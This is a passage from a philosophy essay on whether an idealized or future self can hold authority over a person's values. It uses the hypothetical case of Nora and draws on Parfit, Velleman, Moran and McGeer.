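If a stranger on a train collects barometers, his enthusiasm gives Nora no reason to collect them. She might help him find one, but only because of something she cares about, such as being kind. An idealizing subjectivist says that an ideal self's attitudes make things valuable for Nora, and it seems they could do so only if that self were Nora. Otherwise she would be living by a stranger's tastes. This may be part of why Carlsmith's galaxy-sized self is so unsettling, since it is at best unclear whether that self is Carlsmith.

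One reply is that advice can be good whoever gives it. Nora listens to her dentist even though the dentist is a different person. But the dentist only provides evidence about Nora's teeth, and the reply doesn't show that a different person's attitudes could *make* things valuable for her.

Another reply is that psychological continuity is enough. Parfit imagines that he divides into two people, each psychologically continuous with him. He can't be both, and he thinks he would be neither, but his relation to each would contain what matters in survival. If continuity can justify his special concern for people who aren't him, perhaps it can also give an ideal self authority over Nora even if that self isn't identical to her.

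This makes the requirement easier to meet, but it doesn't help Nora choose. A series of ordinary days, each of which she would remember on the next, could turn her into either the altruist who has avoided the novel or the egoist who has read everything, so both would be continuous with her. The altruist would probably be more closely *connected* to her, since they would share more values. But Parfit claims only that it isn't irrational to care less about a future self because of weaker connections, not that a person has to.

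Parfit once defended this claim with a general principle, that when an important relation holds to a different degree, it isn't irrational to think it has a different degree of importance. He now accepts Kagan's objection that this begs the question against anyone who thinks connectedness is an exception, since the principle holds for all important relations only if it holds for connectedness. He argues instead that connectedness is one of a person's two reasons for special concern about her future, so she can rationally care less about that future when the connectedness is weaker.

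Concern for a future self's interests is different from deference to her values. Parfit describes a boy who starts smoking although he knows that he may suffer for it fifty years later. The boy doesn't identify with the old man he will become, but Parfit thinks he wrongs that man, as he would wrong anyone else he exposed to such a risk. Future selves, like future generations, have no vote and can't defend themselves. This argument, like Pettigrew's view of a person as a group of selves, would give Nora a reason not to leave the egoist penniless. But it wouldn't give her a reason to agree with the egoist about strangers, just as parents who save for their children don't have to adopt their children's politics.

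### Thinking of another self as "me"

Perhaps Nora should give authority to whichever self she can think of from the inside. In "Self to Self", Velleman imagines being Napoleon at the battle of Austerlitz. He pictures the field as Napoleon saw it, feels the general's hand inside his tunic, and imagines saying "I have conquered." The "I" in that remark refers to Napoleon. Velleman himself is not part of what he imagines, so he isn't imagining that David Velleman is Napoleon.

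Such an image has two subjects. The *actual* subject is the person having it, and the *notional* subject is the person from whose point of view it shows the scene. When Velleman imagines being Napoleon, he has to decide that the notional subject is Napoleon, since any officer on the field could have seen the same smoke and mud. When he remembers a battlefield, he doesn't decide who the notional subject is. It is whoever had the experience that the memory comes from, even if Velleman mistakenly believes he was Napoleon at the time.

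Intentions work in a similar way, but concern the future. Suppose Nora intends to phone her mother on Sunday. She pictures dialling the number from the point of view of whoever will have this intention on Sunday, without needing to specify who that is. For Velleman, a person's *real* future selves are those whose points of view she can enter without first picking them out. He calls this relation selfhood, and thinks it is different from being the same person and may matter more to us when we wonder whether we will survive.

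If surgeons transplanted each half of someone's brain into a different body, two people would wake up with her memories and plans. Before the operation, she could still imagine the next morning, but she would first have to specify whose morning she meant. Borrowing a phrase from Bernard Williams, Velleman calls this one thought too many for the intimacy people normally have with their own futures. He thinks she would lose something important, even though two people would carry on her plans.

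Velleman doesn't apply this account to ideal selves, but it seems to imply that most of them are like Napoleon. Nobody will ever read everything, so nobody will remember Nora's present thoughts as someone who has. She can imagine being that ideal self only by stipulating whom she is imagining. The egoist she would become by reading one novel is different, because that woman would remember Nora's hesitation and inherit her plans, even if she then abandoned them.

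But before Nora decides, the altruist and the egoist are both only possible future selves. To compare them, she has to imagine Wednesday as it would be if she had read the novel and then if she hadn't, so she has to specify each time whose Wednesday it is. Which of them becomes her real future self depends on her choice, so she can't use that fact to make it.

Being able to think of someone as "me" also doesn't give that person authority. Velleman can imagine the battle from Napoleon's point of view without gaining a reason to conquer Austria. Nora can anticipate tomorrow's hangover from the inside, and her hungover self is certainly real, but she doesn't have to agree with that self that life is pointless.

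### Predicting one's mind and making it up

When Nora forecasts that the novel would make her an egoist, she treats her future opinions as facts to discover. *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority* (McGeer 2007) discusses Richard Moran's contrast between this attitude and that of a person making up her mind. Someone who says "I guess I am a bit angry with her, given what I just did" has inferred her anger from her behaviour, as an onlooker might. Normally, a person who wonders whether to be angry considers what the other woman did. If she concludes that it was unforgivable, she is angry, and she doesn't have to check her own behaviour to know it.

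Moran imagines someone who can observe her own beliefs and desires with perfect accuracy but has no more control over them than over a stranger's. For Moran, people have a special authority to say what they think because it is up to them to decide what to think, not because they observe their own minds better than others can.

This explains why Nora's forecast doesn't settle her question, even if it is certain to come true. The forecast predicts what the novel would cause her to value. To decide whether to value it, she has to consider whether strangers' troubles give her reason to help them, and the forecast contains no information about that.

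Forecasts of our own beliefs can sometimes settle what to believe. If Nora learned that she would accept a theorem after working carefully through a proof, she could sensibly accept it now. This is because the theorem is true or false whatever she comes to think, and careful work on proofs is a good way to find out which. A realist about value could hope that reading the novel is a similarly good way to find out what is valuable, but an idealizing subjectivist would first have to explain why that procedure counts.

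McGeer agrees with much of this, but thinks Moran asks too much of people. Moran holds that a person's attitudes should follow from her reasoning without further management. If she needs training, drugs or friends' help to want what she has decided to want, he thinks she has inflicted the desire on herself. McGeer replies that reaching a conclusion is often only the start. A new pilot may know that she should trust her instruments over her bodily sensations, but under stress she may need a warning buzzer to keep trusting them.

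McGeer's main evidence comes from two characters in George Eliot's *Middlemarch*. Farebrother, a vicar, secretly loves Mary Garth, but he has helped young Fred Vincy win her promise to marry him if he reforms. When Fred starts gambling again, Farebrother is tempted to say nothing and let him lose her. He doesn't trust himself to resist, so he tells Fred about the temptation. McGeer thinks this way of managing himself from the outside is admirable. The banker Bulstrode, by contrast, does whatever his reasoning recommends, with no inner struggle. He believes God has chosen him as an instrument, and he concludes that even profits from stolen goods are holy if he spends them well. He doesn't notice how much his need to feel important shapes his reasoning.

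McGeer therefore recommends an "agonistic" ideal, in which a person deliberates about what to think but also watches for motives that could corrupt her conclusions or stop her from acting on them. Nora can use her forecast for this. If she knows she is tired of giving, she can ask whether the case for egoism seems good only because it would let her stop. She should be equally suspicious of her altruism, since she may enjoy being needed. If she decides against egoism, she can ask a friend to take the novel away, much as the Russian asked his wife for a promise after he had decided about the land.

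Such techniques are only as good as the decisions they protect. McGeer considers the objection that some American soldiers at Abu Ghraib may have treated their revulsion at torture as a weakness to overcome. She answers that their mistake was in what they decided, but admits she has no recipe for telling a sound misgiving from a mere obstacle. Nora's resentment when she gives money away could be either.

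### If identity were secure

Suppose we could show that the egoist would be Nora in every sense anyone cares about. Nora could then stop worrying that she was handing her life to somebody else or taking orders from a stranger, and she would have the usual reasons to look after the egoist's health and savings. But she would still have to judge egoism by the values she has, by the values it would give her, or by none. Showing that the egoist would be Nora would therefore remove an objection to the trilemma without helping her escape it.

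Now suppose the egoist would be someone else. Nora's decision becomes easier, because she only has to ask whether an altruist should let an egoist take her place, and she can answer that using her altruistic standard. But if losing her ultimate standard would always replace her with another person, she could never adopt a new one, rationally or otherwise. This threat does come from identity, and it is more serious than the trilemma, which at least allows that people can pick new standards.

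It depends, though, on which of her commitments Nora can't lose without ceasing to be herself. The Russian told his wife that his ideals were essential to him. If Nora says the same of her altruism, the egoist would be someone else. But she also wants to be someone who never hides from an argument. If she says that is essential to her, the woman who leaves the novel unread has the weaker claim to be Nora. Her memories and fingerprints would be the same in either case, so she can't use them to work out which commitment defines her. If she has to decide that too, she needs a standard to decide it by.
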